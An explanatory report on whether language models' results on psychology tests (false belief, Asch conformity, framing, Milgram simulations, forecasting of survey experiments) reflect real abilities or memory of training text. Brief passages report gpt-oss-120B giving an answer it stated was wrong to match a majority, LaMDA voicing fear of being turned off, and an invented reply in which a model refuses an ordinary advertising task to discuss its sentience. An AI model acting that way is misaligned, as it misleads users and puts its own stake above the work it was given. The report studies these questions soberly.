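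Research from later in 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) studied 41 open-weight models and, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), found that larger models respond more to what a character knows. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October, still describes leading models' performance as brittle under simple changes. However, the models in the Leiden study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

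The flower story could be a better test with two more versions, one in which Adu looks around the room and one in which he also sees the flower on the suitcase. A model that answered "chest" only when the story didn't mention him looking might just be reading it literally. If it still answered "chest" after Adu had seen the flower, and people did not, the most likely explanation would be that it was recalling the original plot.

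## When a model repeats a famous human result, has it only read about it?

A false-belief story has a right answer, so researchers can alter the story to catch a model that repeats a remembered one. Many famous social psychology experiments have no right answer, only a pattern in how people behave, and researchers who run them on a language model look for the same pattern.

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of people three lines and asked which one was as long as a reference line. The task is so easy that people who answer alone almost never get it wrong. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on some trials, called critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. Participants went along with the group on about 37% of these trials.

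Suppose a language model reads that five other participants have chosen the wrong line, and then chooses it too. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, lists three possible explanations:

- the model shares the human tendency to give in to a majority;
- it recognises Asch's experiment and does what participants in it famously do;
- it is repeating results it remembers from its training text.

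A model that repeats a famous human result may share the tendency behind it, or may have just read about the result. Only a shared tendency would give much reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model that tends to conform to a group might drop a correct objection to an invoice because the other AI agents checking it missed the error.

### The design of PsyAgentBench

To separate these explanations, Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments in which every task comes in several versions. The versions differ in three ways:

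- **Name.** In the named version, the prompt tells the model which experiment it is in, for example a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The unnamed version presents the same task as routine work.
- **Content.** The textbook version uses the familiar material. The invented version has the same structure but new material, such as strings of made-up symbols instead of lines.
- **Persona.** The prompt gives the model no personality, describes it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, or describes it as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

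This makes 12 combinations. Bose ran each one 20 times with 8 to 12 items, and released 41,904 trials in all. Roughly, the three explanations predict:

| If the model... | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shares the human tendency | Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| acts the expected part | Effect if it recognises the task | Little or none | Effect | Effect |
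| repeats remembered results | Effect | None | Effect | Little or none |

The invented material is probably new to the models, but Bose had no way to search their training text for it.

### Conformity appears when the prompt names the experiment

Bose gave the Asch task to three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and two of Meta's Llama models. With no persona, they went along with the wrong majority on these shares of critical trials:

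| Model | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from about 120 trials, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The unnamed results are evidence against a general tendency to give in to majorities, at least on questions this easy. They also show that the familiar set-up of lines and unanimous wrong answers was not enough to make gpt-oss-120B behave like one of Asch's participants.

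Its 83.3% conformity rate doesn't look like a remembered statistic either. A model that reproduced the published rate would conform on about 37% of trials, whereas one that acted out what the experiment is famous for would conform on most trials. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then gave a different one, explaining that it was following the group's consensus. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer, but these replies show that it hadn't simply misjudged the lines.

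Memory of the textbook version may explain more of what Llama 3.3 70B did. When the prompt named the experiment and also gave the model the agreeable persona, it conformed on 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols. The figures for gpt-oss-120B were 96.7% and 85.8%. The persona's sentence about valuing group harmony comes close to telling a model to conform, but it had little effect on Llama when the material was unfamiliar. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models made mistakes on up to 10% of the symbol tasks when they answered alone.

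Naming the experiment may also act as an instruction. A model could follow the word "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" without knowing anything about Asch. Psychologists guard against this in people by hiding the purpose of a study, and Asch's participants thought they were taking a vision test. Bose suggests giving models the wrong name for the experiment, for example by telling a model in the line task that it is in a study of something else. It would also help to call the task "a replication of Solomon Asch's 1951 study", without the word "conformity", because a model would then have to know what Asch found to act on the name.

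In CogGym, models did not match human answers noticeably better on experiments whose papers they could name. But the prompts did not identify the experiment, so the two results are compatible.

### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. Three of them concern errors of judgement.

In an anchoring experiment, people first consider an arbitrary number and then make an estimate. For example, they might say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles and then estimate its length. Their estimates tend to be too close to the first number, the anchor. Bose measured this with an index on which 0 means the anchor made no difference and 1 means the estimate moved all the way to it.

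A framing experiment describes the same options as gains or as losses. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. The first group chooses between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The second group has the same choice, but the certain option is described as 400 deaths. People tend to take the certain option when it is described as lives saved and gamble when it is described as deaths. The size of the effect is the share of the first group that chooses the certain option minus the share of the second group that does.

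The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it. Bose measured how much more often the model continued when the story mentioned an earlier investment.

| Effect | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
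| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The anchoring results fit none of the three explanations. If gpt-oss-120B were repeating the literature or acting the expected part, it should have anchored most on textbook questions when the prompt identified the study as one about anchoring. But on those questions it ignored the anchor and gave the answer it had learned. It adopted the anchor almost completely when asked about an invented quantity, such as a figure for a nonexistent commodity. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available. People often fall between these two cases, knowing something about a quantity but not its exact value. Testing a model for a similar bias would require questions about quantities on which it has only partial information.

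As with conformity, framing had no effect until the prompt named the experiment. The effect was larger for the invented story than for the disease story, whereas memory of the textbook figures would produce the opposite. The model could still have learned the general rule that a framing experiment is supposed to show a difference between gains and losses. But there was only one story of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may come from other details of these two stories.

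The skeptical persona reversed the framing effect in the named versions, to −0.32 for the disease and −0.46 for the invented story. The model now gambled more often when the options were described as gains than when they were described as losses. One possible reason is that the model, told to be comfortable with disagreement, did the opposite of the expected result. It would have to have learned that result first, which again suggests acting. But the persona also changed the answers in the unnamed versions, where the model went from choosing the certain option nearly 100% of the time to about half.

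Nothing produced a sunk cost effect. Bose cites another study in which eight models showed weak or negligible sunk cost effects. The stories in PsyAgentBench state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective, which may make the sensible answer too obvious. Even so, the result matters for interpreting the conformity and framing results, because if naming an experiment always worked as an instruction to produce its famous result, gpt-oss-120B should also have shown sunk cost and textbook anchoring effects.

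### Refusals, personas and copies

The fifth experiment was about favouring one's own group. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided people into groups by trivial criteria, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When sharing out rewards, participants tended to give more to members of their own group. In the invented version of this task, a coin flip assigned the model to a group with a nonsense name.

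With no persona, the model refused to take part in 14.4% of the textbook trials that didn't name the experiment and 23.8% of those that did. For the coin-flip groups, naming the experiment lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Either persona reduced refusals to between 0% and 4.4%. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the model wrote them with curly apostrophes. The software searched for straight ones, so it at first counted the refusals as unreadable replies.

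When the model did share out points in the named textbook version, it favoured its own group by about 0.22 of the total, compared with about 0.35 for people. But that figure leaves out almost a quarter of the trials. If the model would have divided the points equally in all the trials it refused, the overall figure would be

0.22 × 0.762 = 0.17

and if it would have given everything to its own group, the figure would be

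0.22 × 0.762 + 1 × 0.238 = 0.41

The human result lies between the two. So the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-120B favours its group less than people do.

Two more experiments failed for other reasons. One tested whether the model was more willing to grant a demanding request after receiving a favour. The favour made no difference because the persona already determined the answer. The model always agreed when given the agreeable persona and almost never did when given the skeptical one.

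The other concerned false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Bose had copies of the model state a preference and guess how many of the other copies would agree. The guesses were too low by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, the reverse of the human error. They were reasonable guesses for a human group, but the copies agreed with one another far more than people do, so the mistake was to treat repeated runs of one model as a population.

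Together, the experiments provide some evidence that gpt-oss-120B plays an expected role in conformity and framing experiments. They provide little evidence about models in general, because four of the five main experiments used one model, all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Bose tried only one setting for how much the model's answers vary from run to run.

### Milgram's experiment as a story

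In PsyAgentBench the model is the participant. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models write what a series of other people would do. Their method, the *Turing Experiment*, tests whether a model can simulate a whole sample of participants. Ideally, the model's training text contains no data from the experiment, since otherwise the model "may simply repeat the prior data". They acknowledged that this is hard to ensure with models trained by other organisations.

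One of their simulations was of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963. Milgram's participants believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock after every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time, from 15 to 450 volts in 30 steps. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. When participants hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to 450 volts.

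Aher and colleagues simulated 100 people, who differed only in surname and title, with a GPT-3 model from 2022. For each person, the simulation went through the steps in order:

1. A program described the current voltage and what the learner did.
2. The model wrote the participant's next action, starting from a name such as "Mr. Lopez".
3. The same model then judged whether that action was a shock, a refusal or an end to the experiment.
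4. After a refusal, the program added one of the experimenter's four standard replies, and the model wrote another action.

Of the 100 simulated people, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants (65%). With so few human participants, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Of the 25 simulated people who stopped early, 23 did so after the 300-volt level, where the learner starts pounding on the wall.

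The model had almost certainly learned about Milgram's experiment in training, so it could have known that most people obey and that refusals start when the learner falls silent. But it wasn't copying Milgram's report word for word, since in one run it had Ms. Wagner press a red stop button that nobody had mentioned.

So Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario. Participants think they are in a study of which voices best keep a sleepy driver awake. When the driver drives dangerously, the participant has to submerge the driver in water. After the 20th submersion, the driver stops driving and honks the horn, and after the 22nd, the driver makes no sound. Again, 75 of the simulated participants kept obeying after the driver stopped responding, and 25 ended the experiment early. More of them disobeyed or left after the 20th and 22nd submersions.

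This shows that the result did not depend on Milgram's wording or on electric shocks. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't drawing on Milgram's study, because the plot is the same. Aher and colleagues concede that the new scenario resembles the old one and say that some similarity is unavoidable, but they could have changed more of the plot. The driver's protest comes at step 20, the same step at which Milgram's learner starts pounding on the wall. If they had moved the protest to step 10 and the simulated participants had begun to leave there, it would be clearer that the model was responding to the victim's distress rather than following a known plot.

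They also wrote 24 new *garden-path sentences*, which are grammatical but mislead the reader at first. A well-known example is "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The model's simulated participants judged such sentences ungrammatical more often than ordinary ones, and the pattern was similar for published and new sentences.

In another simulation, Aher and colleagues used models to simulate people answering general-knowledge questions from a 2013 study, but some models' answers were too accurate. When real participants estimated the melting point of aluminium, half of them said 240°C or less. The correct figure is 660°C, and at least half of GPT-4's simulated participants gave exactly 660°C. The human estimates had also been published, but the correct figure appears in writing much more often. Smaller, older models did not have this problem, and Aher and colleagues suspect that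 training models to be truthful made them worse at imitating people's mistakes.

### Reproducing old results and predicting new ones

Models in 2022 and 2023 often failed to reproduce well-known findings, though they should have reproduced most of them if they simply repeated what they had read. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the materials from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world had repeated 28 published findings. They could analyse only eight of the 14, because in the other six GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time, leaving too little variation to test. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of those eight. Published reports of these findings had been available for years before it was trained.

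GPT-4 did better in a larger study. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues ran 154 psychology experiments on it and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are harder to guess from common sense, but they are also harder to remember, because a summary of a study may mention only the main result. So the gap doesn't show whether GPT-4 was relying on common sense or memory.

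In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) tested old and new results separately. The old results were gender stereotypes that researchers had already measured in large collections of text. For thousands of word pairs, Lehr's team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how closely the two words were associated in the models' training text. Both models linked women more than men with art, home and reading, and men more than women with science, work and maths, as in the earlier research.

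The models' associations matched the earlier research in direction but not in size. The association of women with home and men with work was the strongest in that research, at 0.94, but the weakest in both models, at 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4. It is therefore very unlikely that the models were repeating the published figures. More likely, they had learned the stereotypes in general, from the same kind of text that the earlier researchers had analysed or from discussions of the subject.

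For the new results, Lehr and colleagues used a dataset on 2.3 million people in 34 countries, which its authors first posted online after the models' training cutoff. The models had to predict how countries would differ in attitudes to sexuality and age and in stereotypes about gender and science. Some of the data came from asking people directly (explicit attitudes), and some from reaction-time tasks designed to reveal automatic associations (implicit attitudes). GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real results as follows:

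| Subject | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Age | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Gender and science | −0.19 | −0.07 |

With 34 countries, a correlation between about −0.34 and 0.34 could easily arise by chance. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. Its correlation was 0.60 for explicit attitudes to sexuality, and none of its other correlations was clearly above zero.

GPT-4 had not seen the new figures for explicit attitudes to sexuality, but its predictions correlated with them at 0.71. This was the one success, and it conflicts with Lehr and colleagues' conclusion that neither model could predict new results absent from its training data. GPT-4 had presumably learned from news reports and other surveys which countries are more accepting of gay people. Using web searches and a database of word use in books, Lehr and colleagues found signs that text covers attitudes to sexuality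 better than the other two subjects.

GPT-4 also gave almost identical predictions for explicit and implicit attitudes to sexuality (a correlation of 0.95), although the two often differ. It seems to have applied what it knew about public opinion to both. In this study, GPT-4's success depended on whether general knowledge helped predict the answer, not just on whether the result was already online.

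The old and new tasks also differed in difficulty. Saying that people associate women with home is easier than ranking 34 countries, so comparing the tasks can't show how much memory of published results helped.

### Seventy experiments on Americans

A much larger test came out in *Nature* two years later. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

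Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message or other material from one condition of an experiment, and the survey question, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this for many hypothetical people in every condition and subtracted one condition's average from another's to get a predicted effect. For example, if simulated people rated a policy at 5.4 out of 7 on average after reading a message and 5.0 without it, the predicted effect would be 0.4.

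The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. Several open-weight models also did well. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects were. Its estimates were about twice the real size, according to researcher Steve Bickley's commentary on the *Nature* study. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still 1.

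Many of the 70 experiments were published after GPT-4's training cutoff, so Ashokkumar and colleagues could compare them with the ones the model might have seen. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the cutoff. In the earlier version it was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole collection.

GPT-4 can't have been repeating remembered results for these studies. They are better evidence than a new version of a famous experiment, such as the sleepy driver, because no one who wrote GPT-4's training text could have known how the studies turned out.

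This comparison doesn't show that memory gave no help with the published studies. Experiments weren't randomly assigned to come out before or after the cutoff, and the later ones may have been easier to predict. The 0.90 correlation for the later experiments is some evidence of this, since a result's absence from the training text can hardly make it easier to predict. If the later experiments were easier, GPT-4 could have done equally well on both sets even though memory helped it with the older ones. A correlation also tends to be higher when the real effects vary more, so two sets of studies can produce different correlations even if the model's typical error is the same.

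A model that predicts the results of unpublished studies may still be relying on published research. If it has learned about fifty studies in which advice from doctors made people more willing to be vaccinated, it can make a good guess about the fifty-first. Human experts do much the same. This is useful for forecasting, but it makes forecasts less reliable for experiments unlike any that researchers have done before. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second collection, of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, although pooled forecasts from experts were no better there. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports a similar worry from researcher Jacy Reese Anthis that simulated participants don't generalize well to new settings.

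A good forecast is also little evidence that the model shares the tendency it predicts. Someone can correctly predict that many people will give in to a wrong majority without ever doing so themselves. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the unnamed Asch task, but it might well have given the right answer if asked what people do. GPT-4 was estimating how Americans would respond, so its success is evidence of knowledge about Americans. It is also unclear whether Centaur, which developers trained on the choices of participants in psychology experiments, shares the tendencies it predicts.

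Other forecasting studies also found that models can predict some results they have not read. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models and 119 experts to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts, but only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had presumably learned from much of the same psychological literature as GPT-4, so exposure to it was not enough for useful forecasts.

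More recent models have predicted results in economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on 39 papers whose results first became public in January 2026 or later, after the models' training had ended. The models read the researchers' registered plans and forecast 889 effects. They did substantially better than a forecast of no effect or of the average effect in the other papers. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, but its average error was higher, at 0.093, because it missed some effects by much more.

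These plans usually state what the researchers expect to find, so a model could do fairly well by trusting their hypotheses, which would be close to behaving as expected. Effects that contradicted those hypotheses would be a stronger test, because a model could predict them only by knowing something that the plan got wrong.

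## What can a score show if the model may have seen the test?

If a model has seen a test, passing it is weaker evidence that the model has the ability the test was designed to measure. How much weaker depends mainly on how often a model without that ability would pass anyway.

### A worked example

Imagine 200 models, 100 that can reason about false beliefs and 100 that can't. A researcher picks one at random and gives it a false-belief test that none of them has seen. Models with the ability pass 95% of the time, and models without it pass 10% of the time by luck. So 95 + 10 = 105 of the 200 would pass, and the probability that a model that passes has the ability is

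95 / (95 + 10) = 90%

Now suppose the test was in the models' training text, and 80% of the models without the ability pass because they have learned the answer. The probability is then

95 / (95 + 80) = 54%

The researcher started at 50%, so this pass is almost worthless as evidence.

A new item can repair much of the damage. Suppose 90% of the models with the ability pass it, but only 20% of those without. For a model that passes both tests, the probability is

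(95 × 0.90) / (95 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.20) = 85.5 / 101.5 = 84%

Nearly all of this comes from the new item. A pass on that item alone would have given 90 / 110 = 82%.

The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that whatever helped a model without the ability pass the first test doesn't help it pass the second. If the new item is the Sally-Anne story with different names, a model that passed by knowing the plot will often pass again. If 70% of such models did, the final figure would be 85.5 / (85.5 + 56) = 60%.

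Researchers often don't know whether a model has seen a test. If there is an even chance that it has, a model without the ability passes 45% of the time on average, and the chance that a model that passes the old test has the ability is 95 / (95 + 45) = 68%.

Failing a familiar test is more informative than passing it. In the example, 5 models with the ability and 20 without it would fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 20%.

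All these figures are invented, but researchers can estimate some of them:

- **The effect of exposure.** Researchers can train a model on test items and measure how much its score rises. Spiesberger and colleagues did something close to this with reworded reasoning problems and found a rise of about 20 percentage points.
- **The pass rate with the ability.** People's pass rate on the same item is a rough stand-in, though it can be well below 95%.
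- **The pass rate without the ability.** This is harder, because researchers would need models that they already know lack the ability, and the test is usually how they hope to find out. They can at least calculate how a simple shortcut would score, such as always naming the object's first location.
- **The starting probability.** This is a judgement. A sceptic who starts at 10% would reach 51% after a pass on the unseen test, but only 12% after a pass on the familiar one.

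### Passing a test and having the ability

Hu and colleagues describe an extreme case, a robot that touches its forehead whenever it senses a red dot. It would pass the mirror test every time even without self-recognition, so its pass is no evidence of that ability. Children who lack self-recognition may still almost never pass.

Hu and colleagues' distinction between matching people's answers and matching their computations may also explain why researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models. Most of the favourable studies show only that the answers match, while altered stories such as the transparent bag are meant to test the computations, so both sides may be right. Some researchers use "theory of mind" more strictly, to mean that the model uses a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer what someone thinks from what they do.

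A model can pass a test without having memorized it or having the ability being tested. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. This shortcut would work even on a new story, but a second version that starts with the fork in the bedroom would expose it.

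A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Hu and colleagues add sentences to the transparent-bag story saying that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Nobody would mention this when acting the story out with dolls. In writing, these sentences may suggest that the narrator wants the reader to ignore the popcorn and rely on the label.

A harder test isn't necessarily a better one, because confusing items make both passes and failures less informative. Suppose an item is so confusing that only 50% of models with the ability pass, compared with 20% of those without it. If a model starts with a 50% probability of having the ability, a pass raises that probability to 50 / 70 = 71%, and a failure lowers it only to 50 / 130 = 38%.

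### The gaming problem

A similar difficulty arises when people ask whether an AI system can feel. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the behaviour that normally indicates feelings, whether or not it has any. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem* in their 2023 *Aeon* essay, *To know if we've created sentient AI*.

Their essay, also published in YFile (2023), starts with how scientists study whether an animal such as an octopus or a crab feels pain. They look for behaviour that pain produces in other animals, such as tending a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. Each sign makes pain more probable. An octopus can't have learned these signs from human writing, so if it shows many different ones, the best explanation is that it feels pain.

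A language model's training text contains the list, along with many descriptions of feelings that readers found believable. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which LaMDA, a Google language model, wrote of "a very deep fear of being turned off". Those words would be good evidence of fear if a person wrote them, but they are much weaker evidence coming from LaMDA, because a model trained to continue human conversations might well produce them without feeling anything. Andrews and Birch stress that this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

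The essay also notes that it would itself become training text. It includes an invented reply in which a model, asked to advertise a soldering iron, refuses and insists on talking about its sentience. A later model that gave this reply could have learned it from the essay.

The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press too hard. The robot measures the pressure and produces the matching expression, and nothing about its design suggests that it feels pain.

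Mimicry in biology is similar. A harmless hoverfly has a wasp's stripes, so stripes are a poor guide to whether an insect can sting. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, defines a mimic as something with a superficial feature that evolved or was designed because it resembles something else. Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober use this idea to argue that it is reasonable to doubt the consciousness of an AI built to imitate superficial features of human behaviour.

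Andrews and Birch want scientists to look for features of a system's internal design that it can't imitate from text. But they don't think current theories of consciousness can identify those features, because the theories are based on evidence from humans. They propose studying animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as octopuses and insects, to find out what the cases have in common.

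In the commentary *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, Evers finds the case for studying these animals compelling but argues that it does not adequately address three issues, including whether the change from carbon to silicon matters.

A later blog post, *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, agrees that gaming is a major threat to behavioural evidence but lists ways to rescue some of it. For example, developers could keep discussions of consciousness out of the training text, or researchers could study a model's internal activity to separate imitation from other causes of the same behaviour. Researchers could also ask many variants of a model about their experiences and give less weight to reports that differ between variants. This last check is the weakest, because variants trained on the same text could all imitate the same thing.

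The gaming problem is less severe for most psychology tests than for sentience. Even if a system imitated every outward sign of pain, it might not feel any. But if a model correctly predicted what people believe in thousands of unfamiliar situations, it would be doing much of what psychologists mean by theory of mind. It might do this differently from people, but "imitation" would not be a good description of a skill that works so widely.

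### An ability learned from text is still an ability

As with coached pupils, the important question is whether the model can apply what it learned to new problems. Novels, news and gossip often describe people who are wrong about where something is or what someone has done. It would be odd to call it contamination if a model learned to reason about beliefs from such text.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments against attributing any mental states to language models. The first is that models fail when a task changes slightly. The second is that we can explain models' behaviour by how it came about, without assuming they have minds. They conclude that neither argument is decisive.

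Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the first kind of reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may have been reusing questions whose answers the student had memorised. They accept this reasoning but point out that a single failure often has another explanation. For example, language models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because their software splits the word into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model doesn't process the letters one by one, so the mistake has more to do with how it receives the text than with how it reasons.

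People make predictable mistakes too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists don't conclude from this that these people can't understand questions, or from the Linda problem that people can't reason about probability. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from one failure, but the argument is much weaker when a model, like the student, fails many versions of a task that people pass.

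### How much can language exposure explain?

Some psychologists think children learn to reason about beliefs partly from language. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred didn't go. Researchers can use a language model to test how much of this reasoning can be learned from language alone.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 new stories for this purpose. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean either watches or is out of the room. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the reader has to supply the next word. The researchers also varied the order in which the story mentioned the two places, which made 16 versions of each story, or 192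 in all. Half of them describe a true belief, so always predicting a false belief would score only 50%.

Of the two places, GPT-3 gave the correct one a higher probability 74.5% of the time, while people were correct 82.7% of the time.

The researchers then asked whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for the human answers. They built a statistical model that predicted people's answers from those probabilities and the wording of the story, and then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition improved the predictions, so GPT-3's probabilities had not captured everything that people took from the story. Trott and colleagues concluded that learning from language may explain part of the human ability, but that people also rely on something else.

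People did better than GPT-3 only after the researchers excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants for failing questions that checked whether they had followed the story. Without these exclusions, people who named one of the two places were right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. The score with the exclusions is probably closer to what an attentive reader can do.

GPT-3 had also learned from more than 200 billion words, compared with an estimated 30 to 110 million for a child by age 10, so its success doesn't show that a child could learn as much from words alone. But children hear language while they watch and talk to people, which may let them learn more from each word.

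After training GPT-3 on ordinary text, OpenAI also trained this version to follow instructions. The version without that extra training got only 60.4% right.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports results for 41 open-weight models on the same 192 passages:

- Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's.
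- Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move.
- Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.
- The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in human answers across passages (R² = 0.26).
- None of the models fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

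The base version of OLMo 2 13B, which had no instruction training, was one of the models that reached the top score. So instruction training isn't necessary to reach GPT-3's score on these stories.

By 2026, however, the stories were no longer new. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same stories to 17 open-weight models and looked for them in the published training text of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They found no sign of them there, so memory of these stories can't explain OLMo's scores. Both models had presumably still learned from many Sally-Anne stories.

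Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. An average score hides this difference. Overall, each extra billion parameters raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%.

The word "thinks" seems to be largely responsible. People who know that Bo went to the store usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". If they say "thinks" instead, they often mean that Alex may be wrong. When a story ended with "Sean thinks the book is in the", models tended to answer as if his belief was false. This made them more accurate if Sean had been out of the room when the book was moved, but less accurate if he had watched. The pattern appeared early, while OLMo 2 was still learning from general text. Instruction training weakened it, and further training for reasoning strengthened it. When the researchers adjusted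 the internal activity associated with "think", the models' answers changed too, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation.

People have the same tendency. In the study of 41 models, the word "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected some of the models, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. The language statistics these models have learned could therefore explain the effect of "thinks" on people, but not the effect of what the character had seen.

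The tendency isn't contamination either, since the models learned something true about how people use the word. But it can still lead a model to the correct answer when the model ignores what Sean saw. On a test with only false-belief stories, those answers would look like theory of mind.

Both follow-ups used fairly small models and mostly looked at the models' next-word predictions. The larger reasoning models in the Leiden study made almost no mistakes on standard stories of this kind, so the 74.5% is not a limit on what models can do. But the companies that make those larger models keep the training text secret, which makes it much harder to work out where the models' ability came from.

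It is also unclear how well one kind of test measures theory of mind in general. Trott and colleagues cite reviews in which people's scores on different theory-of-mind tests often correlate poorly with one another and with social behaviour. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, however, cite evidence that false-belief scores correlate with abilities such as detecting lies and avoiding tactless remarks. Until psychologists settle this, passing such a test is better evidence that a model can track beliefs in stories than that it understands people.

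### When people have seen the test before

Many people have also seen the bat-and-ball question before. *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures* (Bialek and Pennycook, 2017) reanalysed six studies with about 2,500 participants. Those who remembered seeing at least one question from the Cognitive Reflection Test answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for the others.

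Even so, the test predicted other measures about equally well in both groups. These are some of the correlations with test scores:

| Measure | New to the test | Had seen it before |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with numbers | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Verbal intelligence | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Religious belief | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Avoiding other common reasoning errors | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The first three rows come from the largest set of students, about 790, and the last row comes from another 262. Only three of the correlations that Bialek and Pennycook compared differed significantly between people who had seen the test and people who hadn't, and all three were stronger among those who had.

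They suggest two explanations. People who tend to go with their first answer may do so again, because the question seems easy and they have no reason to wonder why they are seeing it twice. Or more reflective people may take part in more studies, in which case exposure didn't cause their higher scores.

*The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) reports on 14,053 people who took the test up to 25 times on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each exposure added only 0.024 correct answers on average. The gain came entirely from the minority who kept spending time on the questions, and later scores still predicted other measures.

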